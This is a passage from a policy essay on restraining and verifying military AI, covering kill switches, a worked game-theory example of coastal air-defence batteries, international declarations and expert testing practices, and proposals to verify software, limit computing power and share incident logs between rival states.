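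Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain uses military AI systems. They also report anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch", which seems to mean that Washington might be able to disable equipment British forces depend on. A short stopping time is an advantage only if the government using the system controls the switch. Britain could make that control a condition of purchase, as well as the right to test each update before installing it.

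The Ukrainian data would also need testing for its new purpose, because it comes from a war in which an unidentified drone is quite likely to be hostile. A model trained on it might be too quick to classify objects over the North Sea as threats in peacetime, even if it had performed very well in Ukraine.

### Restraint without an agreement

A ministry that adopts the criteria may fear that its rivals will not. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war, according to Cole and Wilkinson. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz describe how pressure to adopt autonomous weapons builds as commanders compare human-controlled forces with machines that are faster and perhaps cheaper, until failing to adopt the machines looks irresponsible.

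The invented figures for the two coastal batteries show when the fear is justified. If only one country has a fast battery, it gains 2 units a year and its neighbour loses 4. If both have fast batteries, each loses 14. A country facing a fast battery should therefore keep its own slow, because it then loses 4 units a year instead of 14.

Suppose that the slow side would also be more likely to lose a war, which adds an expected loss of *D* a year. Its total loss is then 4 + *D*, so staying slow is better only if *D* is below 10. If *D* is above 10 for both countries, each will choose the fast setting whatever the other does. Both will lose 14, though neither would have lost anything had both stayed slow. An agreement could prevent that loss if each could trust the other to keep it.

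*D* is probably small, or even negative, for authorised limits and time to stop. A weapon that stays in its area and obeys a halt order is less likely to shoot down its owner's aircraft, whatever the enemy's weapons do. *D* should also be modest for checking planned strikes, which mostly takes staff time. Requiring approval for every shot during a mass missile attack could make *D* much larger, and a government will be reluctant to accept that requirement unless its rivals do too. Restraint may also help in a crisis, because one side can damp an exchange by reacting weakly enough.

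Fujimoto and Benz add that each country may have reason to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. Even a country that distrusts those people may prefer them to machines that pursue military objectives without compassion. Rivals could therefore bargain over human control, because each would benefit from the other's as well as its own.

### What governments and experts have agreed

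The clearest agreement between the United States and China on military AI is that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024. They did not define control or arrange any inspections. Neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so they gave up little by agreeing, and the pledge is weak evidence that either country would accept a limit that slowed its conventional forces.

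The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Its signatories promise to give military AI well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, train people to understand its limits and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises roughly match three of the four criteria, all except cascades, but they are not legally binding. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision dropped that clause.

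Governments made less progress in 2026. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. In September, American and Russian diplomats weakened the draft United Nations text.

Unofficial talks have produced more detailed recommendations. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on after nearly two years of discussion. The experts recommend testing in harsh and changing conditions, fail-safe modes, and plans to prevent catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems. They also want states to publish parts of their testing methods and to develop standards for investigating serious incidents. Until states have more experience, the experts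 advise caution about systems whose effects are unknown or disputed, while Hegseth takes nearly the opposite view in his strategy.

The practices cover the owner's whole system, including how its parts work together, but not how it would interact with a rival's machines. The participants were academics and former officials, so they could not commit their governments to anything. Still, a Chinese and an American testing office could each adopt most of the practices without inspecting the other or revealing any test results.

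### Why inspectors cannot simply check the software

Arms inspectors have usually relied on things they can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the SS-20 and SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

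An inspector could check a program by computing its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If it matches the fingerprint of a version both countries have tested, the file is the same. But the weapon might not run that file next month, because its owner could keep a second version and load it in a crisis. New software could reach 200 drones overnight, whereas building extra missiles takes factories and months. Banning updates would be a poor solution because armies need to correct faults quickly.

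Even unchanged software is hard to judge. Fujimoto and Benz note that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make a decision that causes catastrophic escalation. Researchers can examine some of a model's internal workings, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept, and rival governments would be harder to convince than experts.

Thorough test results would also reveal military secrets. To prove that its battery never fires on airliners, the coastal state might have to show what its radar can distinguish and at what range. If the results showed that the battery performed badly in fog, the neighbour would know when to attack. Publishing only a pass or fail result would protect such details, but the neighbour would have to trust the tester.

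The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent because states agreed to the ban in 1972 but have never settled on a formal system for verifying it. Fujimoto and Benz blame the mixture of governments and private companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the many peaceful uses of the same technology. All three problems also apply to AI, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory.

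### Arms control beyond computing power

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms-control specialists on these problems. They propose tools that would let several countries check a military AI system together. The countries would first agree which code, training data, logs and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) each would share. Fujimoto and Benz also want research on cooperation between adversaries, including simulated negotiations, and on how to detect that people are gradually losing control of military decisions.

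This work could eventually help with all four criteria. Shared logs could show whether a weapon left its permitted area, how long it took to stop and how often officers refused its recommendations. Research on cooperation might reveal how opposing systems could avoid a cascade. But these are research topics, and the authors do not propose a test or a passing score for any of the criteria.

Fujimoto and Benz's more concrete idea is to monitor and perhaps limit the computing power that countries use for military AI. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than a model's judgement. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that computing power tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this.

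Existing evidence gives little reason to use computing power as a substitute for the stability criteria. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 used very little computing power by today's standards. In the 2025 CSIS benchmark, the small Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that recommended force most often. A limit on computing power could still slow an arms race in very large planning systems. But a limit that applied only to military projects would not cover the training of commercial models that armed forces later buy, such as the version of Claude inside Maven.

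Rivals can check some conduct without seeing each other's software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed rules for how their warships and aircraft behaved near each other, and each side could see whether the other was following them. The coastal state and its neighbour could similarly agree to keep armed drones at least 20 kilometres from their boundary, and check this by radar. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour would need 12 minutes to cross the 40-kilometre gap, which is long enough for officers to telephone each other. Either side could break the agreement to attack, but the crossing would give the other some warning.

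Agreements could also make accidents easier to explain. Fujimoto and Benz cite Chris Meserole's argument that a country would find it very hard to calm a crisis after an AI accident that looked like aggression. It might be unable to say why the system failed or promise that it would not fail again. After shooting down the reconnaissance aircraft, the coastal state could at least show its neighbour the battery's logs. If it had sent a fingerprint of those logs to a neutral country every hour, it could prove that nobody had rewritten them since, though not that they were originally accurate.
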